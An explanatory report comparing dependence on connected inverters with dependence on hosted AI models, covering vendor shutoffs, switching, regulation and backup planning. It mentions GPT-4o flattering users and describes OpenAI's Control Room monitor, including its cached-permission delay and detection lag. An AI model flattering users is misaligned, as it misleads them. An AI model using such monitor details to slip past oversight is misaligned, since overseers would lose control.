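An inverter can run without a connection to its vendor only as long as its firmware allows, as Deye's customers discovered. A company that uses a hosted model at least knows that it needs the connection.

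A customer may also be able to do the work without the tool. The developers who lost Fable 5 kept working at about the same pace with an older model. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which the FSB summarises, British financial firms rated only about 16% of the AI uses that third parties had implemented as highly material. For uses of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, the figure was 12%. The firms could presumably do without most of the other uses for a while. But they were rating their own uses, and a firm may not find out what depends on a model until it is gone.

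Nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). But Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said most current uses involve limited autonomy. When a model drafts memos that an analyst could write, the analyst can take over if the model fails.

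That fallback weakens as people hand over whole tasks. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) cites Anthropic figures showing that the share of task-related exchanges on Claude.ai that counted as automation rose from 27% to 39% between January and August 2025. A bank analyst who has not written a memo for two years will be slower at it, and the bank may no longer employ enough analysts to do the work without AI. So customers can become more dependent on a vendor even if the vendor and its product stay the same.

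### Switching alone and switching together

AI customers can usually switch much faster than owners of energy equipment. Enercon needed nearly eight weeks to reconnect most of its turbines, while Fable 5's users moved to Opus 4.8 almost immediately. Customers that have trained their own variant of a model take longer.

It is harder to tell how many suppliers a customer can choose from. The British survey asked firms to name their main providers of models, data and cloud computing. The top three model providers made up 44% of those named in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. Computing is more concentrated, with the top three cloud companies accounting for 73% of financial firms' AI infrastructure, according to The Corporate Law Journal's *FPC's April Warning*.

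Huawei, Sungrow and SMA together shipped about 57% of the inverter capacity that went to Europe between 2015 and 2023. On these figures, the supply of AI models to British finance in 2024 was less concentrated than the supply of inverters to Europe, but the supply of the underlying computing was more concentrated. The comparison is rough because the survey counted how often firms named a provider, not how much they used it, so a bank that sent a million requests to one provider and ten to another would have named both. The figures are also old for a fast-moving market, and Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026) describes British firms as increasingly dependent on outside suppliers.

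Concentration matters most when everyone has to switch at the same time. Suppose a provider handles a share s of all requests and fails, and all its customers move to its rivals. The rivals' load then grows by

Increase in load = s / (1 − s)

If a provider with 10% of the market failed, its rivals would have to handle 11% more requests. The increase would be 43% for a provider with 30% of the market and 100% for one with half. Rivals with enough spare capacity to handle 20% more requests could replace a provider with at most a sixth of the market.

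The real increase would probably be smaller, because some work can wait and some customers would make do with smaller models. Still, a company that switches to a second provider in five minutes during a test learns very little about how the switch would go on a day when thousands of others do the same. European grid operators must keep a reserve for the sudden loss of two large nuclear units, but AI providers have no similar duty to keep machines free for a rival's customers.

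The withdrawal of Fable 5 was a mild test of this, since Opus 4.8 could presumably run on the machines Fable 5 had used.

In early 2025 the FSB surveyed financial authorities in 19 jurisdictions and found little evidence that any were studying in depth how easily firms could replace an AI service. It suggested that they collect estimates of how much switching would cost and how long it would take.

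The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record more recent evidence from a group that advises British regulators, whose members come from banks, technology companies and other organisations. Some members had surveyed their professional contacts. They reported limited alternatives for models and computing, and a growing reliance on software hosted by suppliers, which may be harder to replace. The evidence is weak because the members surveyed their own contacts, and the views are theirs, not the Bank's, but it supports the same conclusion as the older figures.

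### From many customers to a wider system

A power grid physically connects its users, so a large enough loss of generation affects all of them, including those without solar panels. The failure of a hosted AI model affects non-customers only indirectly. They may depend on work that one of the model's users can no longer deliver, or they may use a rival service that becomes overloaded when the model's users switch to it.

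These links are looser and mostly slower, so people have more time to step in. But AI services have no equivalent of a grid operator, who watches the whole system and can call on reserves.

In finance, the evidence so far suggests that losing an AI model would not endanger the system. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded in April 2026 that firms had not yet adopted AI in ways that present systemic risk, according to The Corporate Law Journal, though the committee thought this was changing quickly. Six months earlier, the Financial Stability Board had found "apparently limited use for critical functions". Both bodies are responsible for identifying such risks, which makes their conclusion more credible.

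The committee reached its view before Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK financial regulators’ tone shifts on AI after frontier models access shock* that British regulators then sharpened their warnings.

One study suggests that AI outages can already affect people other than the provider's customers. Cheng, Lin and Zhao, whose 2024 working paper the FSB cites, found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in the volume of trading, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. Apparently, enough investors used ChatGPT for its outages to show up in market data. These changes weren't necessarily harmful, since some investors may trade better without a chatbot.

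Regulators take seriously the possibility that many firms could be disrupted at once. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the FSB's chair, told financial firms and their suppliers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". His main concern was AI-assisted cyberattacks, not a provider withdrawing its model.

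Walker (2026), in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, reports that third parties caused about a third of the technology failures covered by the first annual report under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act. Most of these suppliers probably have nothing to do with AI, but the figure shows that financial firms' reliance on outside technology is already a common source of failures.

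The same law lets regulators designate a supplier as critical and supervise it directly. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. According to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026), officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 said specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, but gave no date.

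Britain has similar powers. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) quotes Meg Hillier, chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, as saying the powers were still "sitting unused" in April. A minister expected the first decisions later in the year.

Regulators consider the big cloud providers essential to finance today and expect some AI developers to become essential too. The distinction is somewhat blurred, because many customers use the developers' models through those same clouds.

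### Failures that nobody notices

The premises about carrying on alone and finding a substitute depend on customers knowing that something is wrong. Customers eventually notice a dead inverter, because the lights go out or the app shows no production. But customers who get plausible but wrong answers from a model have no reason to look for a substitute.

Members of the Bank of England's consortium drew this distinction between outages and shared errors in finance. An outage at a provider can cause problems that spread within minutes, but everyone can see the outage. Errors that many firms share may spread gradually and become apparent only when someone compares results across firms.

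Asking more copies of the model to check the work can make matters worse. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* explains that copies with the same flaw will agree with each other, and supervisors normally take agreement as a sign that the answer is right. If three copies misread a letter in the same way, their matching answers look much like those of three careful readers.

Bad settings on an inverter are easier to detect than faults in an AI model. Voltage and frequency have permitted ranges, and instruments elsewhere on the grid will register a deviation whatever the inverter reports. No instrument measures whether a model's summary is accurate, so someone usually has to read the original to find out.

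Harm from AI models usually builds more slowly, which partly makes up for this. Bad inverter settings could disturb a grid within seconds, before anyone could react. Most wrong answers from a model cause harm one case at a time, so the provider can limit the harm if it finds the fault early.

### Four arrangements compared

| | Connected inverter | Hosted model from one provider | Same model through several clouds | Open-weight model run by the customer |
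|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can one party stop or change every unit? | Every unit that is online | Yes | The model's maker can, with the clouds' help; one cloud cannot | No |
| Could a mistake, attack, order or commercial motive lead to this? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No vendor has the access |
| Do units stop without the vendor? | Usually not, unless the firmware stops them | Yes | Only if every cloud loses the model | No |
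| Are substitutes too slow? | Often: days to months | Minutes for many single customers, unknown for all at once | Fast if one cloud fails; if the maker withdraws the model, the same as with one provider | The customer needs none if the developer disappears |
| Would the joint loss harm a wider system? | Possibly, if a maker's fleet stops or misbehaves on a sunny day | Probably not yet in finance | As with one provider | A shutdown by the developer cannot happen, but copies share flaws |

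The argument applies best to a hosted model from a single provider, though some parts carry over better than others. The provider has more complete control over its product than an inverter maker does, and the model stops working entirely without the provider. An individual customer is therefore more exposed to an AI provider than to an inverter maker. However, customers can replace a model faster than an inverter, at least if they don't all switch at once, and a model failure does not spread through a physical network. The danger to a wider system is therefore better supported today for an inverter maker with several gigawatts online than for an AI provider.

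Buying one model through several clouds protects against only some failures. It would have helped when part of AWS failed in October 2025, if the other clouds had spare capacity, but it didn't help in June 2026 because every seller had to withdraw Fable 5.

The argument fails at its first step if the customer runs an open-weight model. But the customer then takes on other work, including maintaining the machines and installing safety fixes.

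### A hospital group that relies on one model

A hypothetical group of four hospitals buys three tools from three software companies. The triage tool suggests how urgently each emergency patient needs a doctor. The coding tool turns doctors' notes into the standard codes that insurers use for payment. The scheduling tool assigns beds and operating theatres. All three tools send their requests to the same hosted model.

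The hospital's contracts name three suppliers, so its managers may think they have spread their risk. Business Quarter says banks may likewise depend on a model's developer even when their contract is with another software company. According to EconoTimes, Weistroffer (2026) warned in the ECB paper *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* that shared AI technology can expose institutions to the same risks even if they use it for different tasks.

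If the model stops working one morning, medical coding can wait because late codes only delay payments. Scheduling can wait a few hours because the staff already have that day's plan, but triage is needed immediately because patients keep arriving.

Suppose 80 emergency patients arrive each hour and eight triage nurses are on duty. With the AI model, each nurse can assess 12 patients an hour, or 96 in total. Without it, each can assess only eight, or 64 in total, so the queue grows by 16 patients an hour. After four hours, 64 people are waiting. If the model comes back then, the next patient to arrive will wait about 40 minutes, and the nurses will need another four hours to clear the queue. Nurses would normally spot the obvious emergencies at once, so the patients at risk are those who are sicker than they look.

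Before the group bought the tool, it had 11 triage nurses on duty, who could assess 88 patients an hour by hand. If it had kept them all, an outage would have caused no queue. The group became dependent on the model when it used the tool's efficiency to cut staff, which was probably also why it bought the tool.

The group has two extra nurses on call, enough to keep up with triage by hand or to take over scheduling, but not both. It can therefore cope if either tool fails, but not if both are down together for long.

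How often that happens depends on whether the tools share a model. Suppose each model is unavailable 0.5% of the time. If the three tools used separate models that failed independently, at least one tool would be down for about 131 hours a year, but two or more would be down together for only about 39 minutes. If they shared one model, there would be only about 44 hours of outages a year, but all three tools would be down the whole time.

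Whether the outage harms patients elsewhere depends on which model neighbouring hospitals use. The group can ask ambulances to take patients to those hospitals, which then act like reserve capacity on a power grid. If they use the same model for triage, they will have queues too. The group has no say in which model they buy and may not know which one they use.

If the group ran an open-weight model on its own computers, it would not depend on the provider to keep the model running. But if all three tools ran on one server, a fault in the server room would still stop them all at once. The neighbouring hospitals would be unaffected and could take patients, so the failure would be much less likely to spread across the region.

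Now suppose the model stays online, but an update makes it slightly worse at recognising heart attacks with unusual symptoms. The group sees ten patients a day with dangerous conditions that are easy to miss. The triage tool used to underrate 4% of these cases and now underrates 6%, which raises the number of dangerous misjudgements in a 30-day month from 12 to 18. Even at the old rate, a month could easily have 16 by chance, so the group's doctors would have little reason to suspect the model.

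The other tools may make the error even harder to detect. When a patient's condition is underrated, the scheduling tool assigns a later bed, and the coding tool, working from the same notes, may record a milder condition. An auditor who compares the three records would then find that they agree.

Across 100 such groups, the monthly total would rise from about 1,200 to 1,800, far more than chance could explain. Someone who collected the outcomes from all the groups would see the change within weeks, but no single hospital has those figures.

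## Limiting the vendor's switch and preparing to do without it

If someone did trace the missed heart attacks to the update, the provider could restore the earlier version for all 100 hospital groups in about a day, without the hospitals doing anything, as OpenAI did for its users when GPT-4o began flattering them. A control channel that can stop or damage a whole fleet is also the fastest way to repair it, so abolishing the channel would remove that protection too. The practical questions are who may use the channel, how much they can change at once, and how customers can keep working if the vendor's service becomes unavailable.

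### Why keep a remote switch at all?

Sungrow fixed the flaw in its cloud platform within a day because the flaw was on its own servers. If the flaw had been in the inverters at all 470,000 European installations, and technicians had needed to visit each site, the repairs would have taken about five years at the pace of Germany's 50.2-hertz retrofit.

A vendor may also need to shut down a dangerous product when its owners do nothing about it. For example, some owners of Deye's balcony inverters never installed the free safety relay, so Deye used an update to stop the unsafe units.

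On 28 July 2026, the US communications regulator, the FCC, restricted foreign inverters. The same day, it waived rules that would have kept makers from sending protective software updates to models it had already authorised. It presumably considered an inverter with known security holes more dangerous than one its maker could still reach. The waiver lasts until at least January 2029, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Many of the inverters will still be running then, and if the FCC lets the waiver lapse, their owners may be left with flaws that nobody is allowed to fix remotely.

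### Stopping a job in 35 seconds

AI developers have another reason to want a switch: a model may itself start doing something harmful. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks the work models do in the company's research infrastructure, such as training runs, tests and data processing. The system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

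*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a monitoring model that reads the reasoning and actions of the model at work. If it finds a problem, it raises an alarm or pauses the job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request if it does not. The delay of up to 35 seconds, which OpenAI wants to eliminate, occurs because the servers keep a temporary copy of the permissions.

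The 35 seconds start when a person or system decides to stop the job. They don't include the time it takes to notice that the model is misbehaving, which could be much longer.

Control Room uses a permission check, much like the one that Deye says stopped its inverters. If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse every request it governs until it works again. Engineers call this "failing closed". Enercon's turbines, by contrast, kept running on their own when they lost their satellite link.

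Each design suits its setting. OpenAI loses some time if a research job stops by mistake, but a job that continues without supervision might do real damage. Stopping a turbine by mistake loses electricity, and the turbine's own controller can already deal with a storm. But if customers' requests depended on a check that fails closed, that check would be a new common cause of failure. If the checking system were down 0.1% of the time, every customer would lose almost nine hours of service a year, even if the models never failed.

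We can therefore infer little from the 35-second figure about how, or how fast, OpenAI would cut off customers. According to 凤凰网, the company said its public services have a more centralised design and existing measures for taking models down and handling emergencies. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the same month, also treats the containment of models during research separately from their use by staff and from their release to the public.

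Developers can pause their own work without shutting off models that customers are using. Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research to improve later models, and that it postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. These delays may cost the company money, but no insurer or hospital lost a model it was using.

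A precise switch also lets a provider stop one agent or account after release without withdrawing the whole model. In June, Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans, so everyone lost access to Fable 5.

### Blocking a model before anyone depends on it

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to have a switch too. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes letting the government block the release of an advanced model that fails technical tests, or reverse the release if the model is already out. It compares these models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they may fly. The power would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The proposal includes safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

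Amodei published this on 10 June 2026. Two days later, the government ordered the restrictions that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. The official concern was cybersecurity, which is on Amodei's list.

In November Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out five principles for legislation. In the passage on blocking, which Stanton quotes, the essay says the government should be able to stop training and internal use, as well as commercial releases, if they present an unacceptable risk to the public. It says a defined administrative process should prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Amodei still opposes a general pause in AI development, which the essay calls infeasible and undesirable.

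The timing of government intervention matters a great deal to customers. Blocking a training run takes away a model they have never used. Reversing a release disrupts them more the longer the model has been on sale, because they write software around it and some train their own variants. The Fable 5 order came three days after release. Two years after release, the same order could have been a disaster for some companies. This is a good argument for testing early, but recalls are still necessary because some faults appear only when millions of people use a model. None of Amodei's five principles is about customers who already depend on a model.

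The details of such a law could easily make it ineffective. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented on a framework that requires the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to evaluate each model before release. The centre could not block the release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead. The institute points out that the requirement would therefore bind only to the extent that the centre had enough staff and tools to keep up. With only about five leading developers to test, hiring enough evaluators seems better than letting developers release models before their evaluations are finished, although a deadline does protect developers from an agency that blocks a model by never finishing its report.

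Critics also distrust Anthropic's motives. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse the company of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace. These concerns are a reason to check who would benefit from each clause, but not an argument against a government power to block dangerous models. Amodei's November essay agrees that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone, because one company that doesn't go along with the others can put the public at risk.

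These are still proposals. Democrats take control of Congress in January and say AI will be a priority, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation they pass.

### Four rules about foreign inverters

Governments have moved further on inverters than on AI models, and they have chosen quite different tests for deciding which equipment is too risky.

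| Rule | What triggers it | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania's law of November 2024 | Remote access from China to the management system of a solar, wind or storage site | Sites of 100 kilowatts or less |
| EU funding guidance of April 2026 | A supplier that counts as high-risk | Projects without EU money |
| FCC listing of July 2026, narrowed in August | Foreign production of an inverter that works with the grid and can have a remote connection | Models already authorised, and those that count as American |
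| US Executive Order 14420 of August 2026 | A connection between large-scale grid equipment and certain foreign entities | Whatever the Department of Energy decides not to restrict |

Only the Lithuanian law targets the control channel. In principle, an owner can keep a Chinese inverter and cut the maker's access, although Reuters described the law in May 2025 as restricting Chinese inverters by default. The law's weak point is that it exempts systems below 100 kilowatts. Makers usually lose direct access to large solar farms anyway but keep it for rooftop systems, most of which fall below that limit. If the rest of Europe copied the limit, 600,000 exempt houses with 5 kilowatts each would together have 3 gigawatts, as much as the grid's reference incident. Lithuania's energy minister told Reuters that the ban could be extended to smaller systems. The Czech cybersecurity office has warned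 about Chinese inverters in small power plants, according to pv magazine's *EU moves to restrict funding for projects using inverters from high-risk suppliers*.

The European Commission set conditions on EU funding instead of imposing a ban. Its guidance tells EU-funded projects to meet the latest cybersecurity standards and exclude high-risk suppliers. Projects already in preparation that connect to the EU grid got a transition period if they notified the Commission by 1 May and applied for a decision before 1 November. Projects outside the EU with no link to its grid have until 15 April 2027 to phase out inverters from high-risk suppliers. The Commission also allows exceptions, such as when excluding a supplier would delay a project by more than a year. Households that buy rooftop systems without EU money can still choose any brand, so the guidance hardly affects the systems over which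 makers have the most control. The Commission began revising the EU's Cybersecurity Act in January, and a general law could apply more widely.

The American listing applies by place of production. The FCC's July notice covered foreign-made inverters "regardless of the nationality of the producer", so it treated German-made inverters the same as Chinese-made ones. Makers can ask the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security for a conditional approval. The August revision limited the listing to inverters that work with the public grid and clarified that wired connections count as much as wireless ones. It also exempted inverters that qualify for a manufacturing tax credit, and those made in the United States with American components worth more than 65% of the total component cost, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029.

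Davis Wright Tremaine advises that models the FCC authorised before the listing may still be imported, sold and used. The listing therefore changes the fleet slowly, mainly as makers release new models. The executive order that followed on 26 August could act faster, because it allows the Department of Energy to restrict transactions involving equipment already in service.

### What China, the makers and the buyers say

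China's embassy in Washington has called such accusations a smear, and makers such as APsystems say their products meet European cybersecurity standards. Such a company could reasonably complain about losing a contract because of its home country.

But such standards mainly test how well a device keeps outsiders out. They cannot show whether its maker would obey an order from its own government. The European and American restrictions address the possibility that it would, and a Chinese maker cannot easily prove otherwise. It could give up its remote access, and the Lithuanian approach at least allows that.

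Excluding suppliers could be expensive. Abnett, Twidale and Chestney reported that the EU's curbs risk slowing the expansion of solar power. By DNV's figures, replacing the 168 gigawatts that Huawei and Sungrow shipped to Europe between 2015 and 2023 would have required other makers to ship 92% more than their 182 gigawatts. Those makers could build factories over several years, which is much easier than replacing a failed AI provider overnight. But most of the world's inverter factories are in China, so a quick change would probably cause shortages or higher prices. In the United States, the exemption for models already authorised spreads the cost over time but leaves the old fleet as it is.

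A more basic objection to import rules is that equipment from another country still has a control channel. Products from Germany's SMA and America's EG4 have had security flaws too. An import rule can make it harder for one foreign government to give orders through that channel, but it does almost nothing to protect against mistakes, commercial disputes or intruders who steal the vendor's access. It can also make the fleet less diverse if it leaves buyers with two or three approved makers instead of ten.

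The rules still have some use, because a hostile government is the party that might order several companies to act at once. But the owner of a newly approved inverter needs most of the protections that the owner of the old one needed.

### Let the unit run by itself

The surest protection against a stop command is a unit that works without the vendor and does not have to accept its commands. An inverter can already run offline. Large sites can also install a one-way connection, which sends measurements out and lets no commands in, so the maker can still see faults but cannot act on them. Neither arrangement removes anything already in the firmware, such as Deye's permission check. To find such a check before buying, an owner would need to disconnect a sample inverter for several weeks and see whether it keeps working, though this test would miss a check that runs once a year.

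Local operation can also include limits that no remote command can change. If an inverter rejected any setting outside a fixed range, an intruder in the maker's cloud could still switch it off but could do less damage while it was running.

Fixed limits are harder to correct if they turn out to be wrong. In Hawaii, the official settings were dangerous, and Enphase could fix them remotely because the limits were not locked. Otherwise, someone would have had to visit the houses. A sensible compromise might be to lock the widest safe range and let the vendor adjust settings within it, though engineers do not always know the safe range in advance.

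A hosted model can't run locally. The nearest equivalent is to keep the surrounding software useful when the model is down. For example, the insurer's program could show the clerk the original letter instead of an error message.

### Send updates in stages

With staged updates, a vendor changes a few units first, waits, and continues only if they keep working. Suppose a faulty update stops one inverter in 200. If the vendor sent it to a fleet of 500,000 at once, about 2,500 would stop. If the vendor first updates 1,000 randomly chosen units, about five should stop, and the chance that none do is less than 1%. A trial of only 100 units would miss the fault about 61% of the time.

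After an update caused its 2024 outage, CrowdStrike promised to release updates of that kind in stages. Cloudflare's oversized file and Google's faulty settings change were also good candidates for staged release.

Staged updates are just as useful for AI models if someone compares results. Suppose the provider had given the update that missed heart attacks to five of the 100 hospital groups and collected their outcomes for a month. Those five would have made about 90 dangerous misjudgements instead of the usual 60, a difference too large to blame on chance. The update would have caused about 30 extra misjudgements instead of 600. Thirty is still a lot, so the provider would also want to test the update on old cases first.

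Some faults pass every stage of a staged rollout. Germany's solar systems worked normally until the grid frequency reached 50.2 hertz, so a trial in normal weather on a normal grid would not have revealed the problem. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o did well with the small group who tried it first because they liked it. An update can also contain a fault set to take effect on a date after every unit has installed it. An intruder with the vendor's access will skip the stages unless the units enforce them.

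An inverter could enforce them by waiting a random number of days before it installs anything. If a maker's fleet had 10 gigawatts and each unit waited up to ten days, about 1 gigawatt would change per day. That would leave about three days to notice a problem before it affected 3 gigawatts. The same delay would slow down an urgent repair and give attackers more time to use the flaw. The maker therefore needs a way to shorten the wait in an emergency, and it would be sensible to require a second person's approval to use it.

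### Give two parties a say

Splitting authority means the vendor cannot make certain changes alone. For example, a vendor might be able to shut down one faulty inverter by itself but need the grid operator's approval to shut down more than 100 megawatts in a day. This would protect against a dishonest employee or a stolen password at the vendor. If the second party is in another country, it could also refuse an order from the vendor's government.

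The second approver has to seriously consider whether to refuse. In June, AWS's customers would not lose Fable 5 until AWS acted, but the order carried criminal penalties, so AWS had every reason to comply the same day. Two companies were involved, but neither seriously considered refusing.

The two parties also need separate systems, or they can share a flaw, as Sungrow's four regional servers did. If the maker and the grid operator approve commands through the same web platform, an intruder there may be able to give both approvals.

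Under split authority, both parties can still miss a mistake, and a grid operator is unlikely to inspect a firmware file line by line. Split authority could also delay an urgent stop, so the rule should depend on the number of units. A single overheating battery needs to stop at once, but a command to stop 50,000 batteries is rare enough to justify a telephone call.

### Notice, and what European banks must put in their contracts

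A customer can ask for a contract that forbids sudden withdrawal. Notice gives people time to move, but judging by Kim's figures, they often waste that time unless the notice is long. A short trial shutdown a month before the real one would probably get more attention than another email.

Advance notice makes little sense when a provider discovers a serious weakness in a model, because attackers would have 90 days left to exploit it. Customers can still ask for a ready replacement, for example by having the provider promise to keep the previous model running for some time after each release. Opus 4.8 served as the replacement in June. Keeping the previous model available doesn't help if both models share the weakness or if an order covers both.

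The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires most financial firms, including banks, to document, test and review an exit plan for any technology service that supports a critical or important function. Their contracts must set notice periods, and contracts for these functions must also include a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service while the firm moves elsewhere. These duties fall on the firm, so they apply to a contract with an AI developer even if regulators have not designated that developer as critical.

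Once a supplier is designated, a European authority can supervise it directly by requesting documents, carrying out inspections and recommending changes. If the supplier withholds information, the authority can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. As a last resort, national regulators can make banks suspend their use of a designated supplier until it has dealt with the risks. Like the vendor's switch, this power could cut off many customers at once, although the regulators who hold it are responsible for those customers' stability.

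No contract could have kept Fable 5 running in Europe in June. A contract can bind the supplier to a transition period, but an American company will obey an American order backed by criminal penalties and argue about the contract later. Damages help a customer that loses money but are of little use to a hospital without a triage tool or a house without running water.

A contract works better against the vendor's own commercial decisions. It could bar the vendor from disabling equipment because of a dispute with a distributor, whoever sold it, and require that an independent party hold any unlocking codes. With these terms, a phone call might have been enough to unlock the equipment in Costa Rica, where the owner waited 16 days. But people who buy grey-market equipment usually have no contract with its maker, so a consumer law would protect them better.

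### A second supplier that works on the day

A second supplier can help even where no contract would help, as long as it does not fail at the same time as the first. How much it helps depends on what the two suppliers share and on whether changing from one to the other works.

Suppose the insurer normally uses supplier A, which is down 0.5% of the time, and keeps as a backup supplier B, which is down 1% of the time. If the two fail independently, both are down at the same time 0.5% × 1% = 0.005% of the time, or about 26 minutes a year.

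Now suppose both run on the same cloud service, which is down 0.1% of the time, and that this downtime is already part of each supplier's total. A's own faults then account for 0.4% and B's for 0.9%. The insurer has no service for

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.004 × 0.009 ≈ 0.1036% of the time

or about nine hours a year. The shared cloud causes all but about 19 minutes of that. Paying for a more reliable version of B, or adding a third supplier on the same cloud, could save at most those 19 minutes. Moving B to another cloud would save more than eight hours.

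An untested backup can be just as bad, because the access key may have expired or instructions written for A may produce nonsense when given to B. If the switch to B fails one time in five, the insurer is again without service for about nine hours, even though the two suppliers share nothing.

| Arrangement | Time without service per year |
|---|---|
| A alone | 44 hours |
| A and B independent, switch always works | 26 minutes |
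| A and B share a cloud service | 9 hours |
| A and B independent, switch fails one time in five | 9 hours |
| Shared cloud and unreliable switch | 16 hours |

The table leaves out the time it takes to notice an outage and switch. If A's outages last two hours on average, there are about 22 a year. If noticing and switching takes 15 minutes each time, that adds another five and a half hours of downtime a year, far more than the 26 minutes in the best case. Automatic switching can reduce the added time to a few minutes a year, but if thousands of companies use it, they may overload B.

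A good way to test the backup is to use it continuously, for instance by sending it 5% of ordinary requests. An expired key then shows up within hours, and staff can compare the two models' answers. This costs little with hosted models, because customers usually pay for what they use. The larger expense is keeping two sets of instructions and checks up to date, and it grows considerably if the company has trained its own variant of A's model.

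A 5% share does not show whether B could take the full load. The insurer could pay B to reserve capacity, but it would pay every month whether or not A fails. If an hour without summaries costs the insurer €500, a backup that works as intended saves about €22,000 a year, so a reservation is not worth more than that. The calculation would be very different for a hospital's triage tool.

A second supplier also protects less against wrong answers than against outages, because different models often make the same mistakes. And if both suppliers were American, a government order covering all advanced American models would cut off both at once.

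### An open-weight model in reserve

A customer that keeps an open-weight model on its own machines has a fallback that no provider can withdraw. It would have kept working during June's suspension and the Memphis and Cloudflare outages. According to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, an open Chinese model helped Hugging Face, the company that runs one of the model leaderboards, fend off OpenAI's strongest model. The newsletter described this as in tension with Amodei's view that open weights don't necessarily help defenders more than attackers. The case suggests that an open model can be good enough in an emergency, though one case cannot settle the argument about defenders and attackers.

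The main cost is hardware. Machines that could replace supplier A entirely would sit idle more than 99% of the time. A company can spend less by covering only its urgent work. The hospital group, for example, would need enough capacity for triage, while coding could wait. It could also run the open model every day for simple tasks and use those machines for triage during an outage. Renting the model from a hosting company would be cheaper still, but the hosting company could then shut it off.

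The customer also has to maintain the model, including any safety fixes. The best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest hosted ones, and a copy downloaded two years ago and not tested since may be a poor substitute. Amodei proposes that governments be able to reverse the release of unsafe models, but they could not do this once customers have downloaded the weights.

Some work can go back to being done by hand. For the hospital group, returning to 11 triage nurses on each shift may cost more than any second supplier, so it might instead keep more nurses on call and have staff practice assessing patients without the tool for an hour every few months. These drills would keep the nurses in practice and let managers see how quickly the queue grows.
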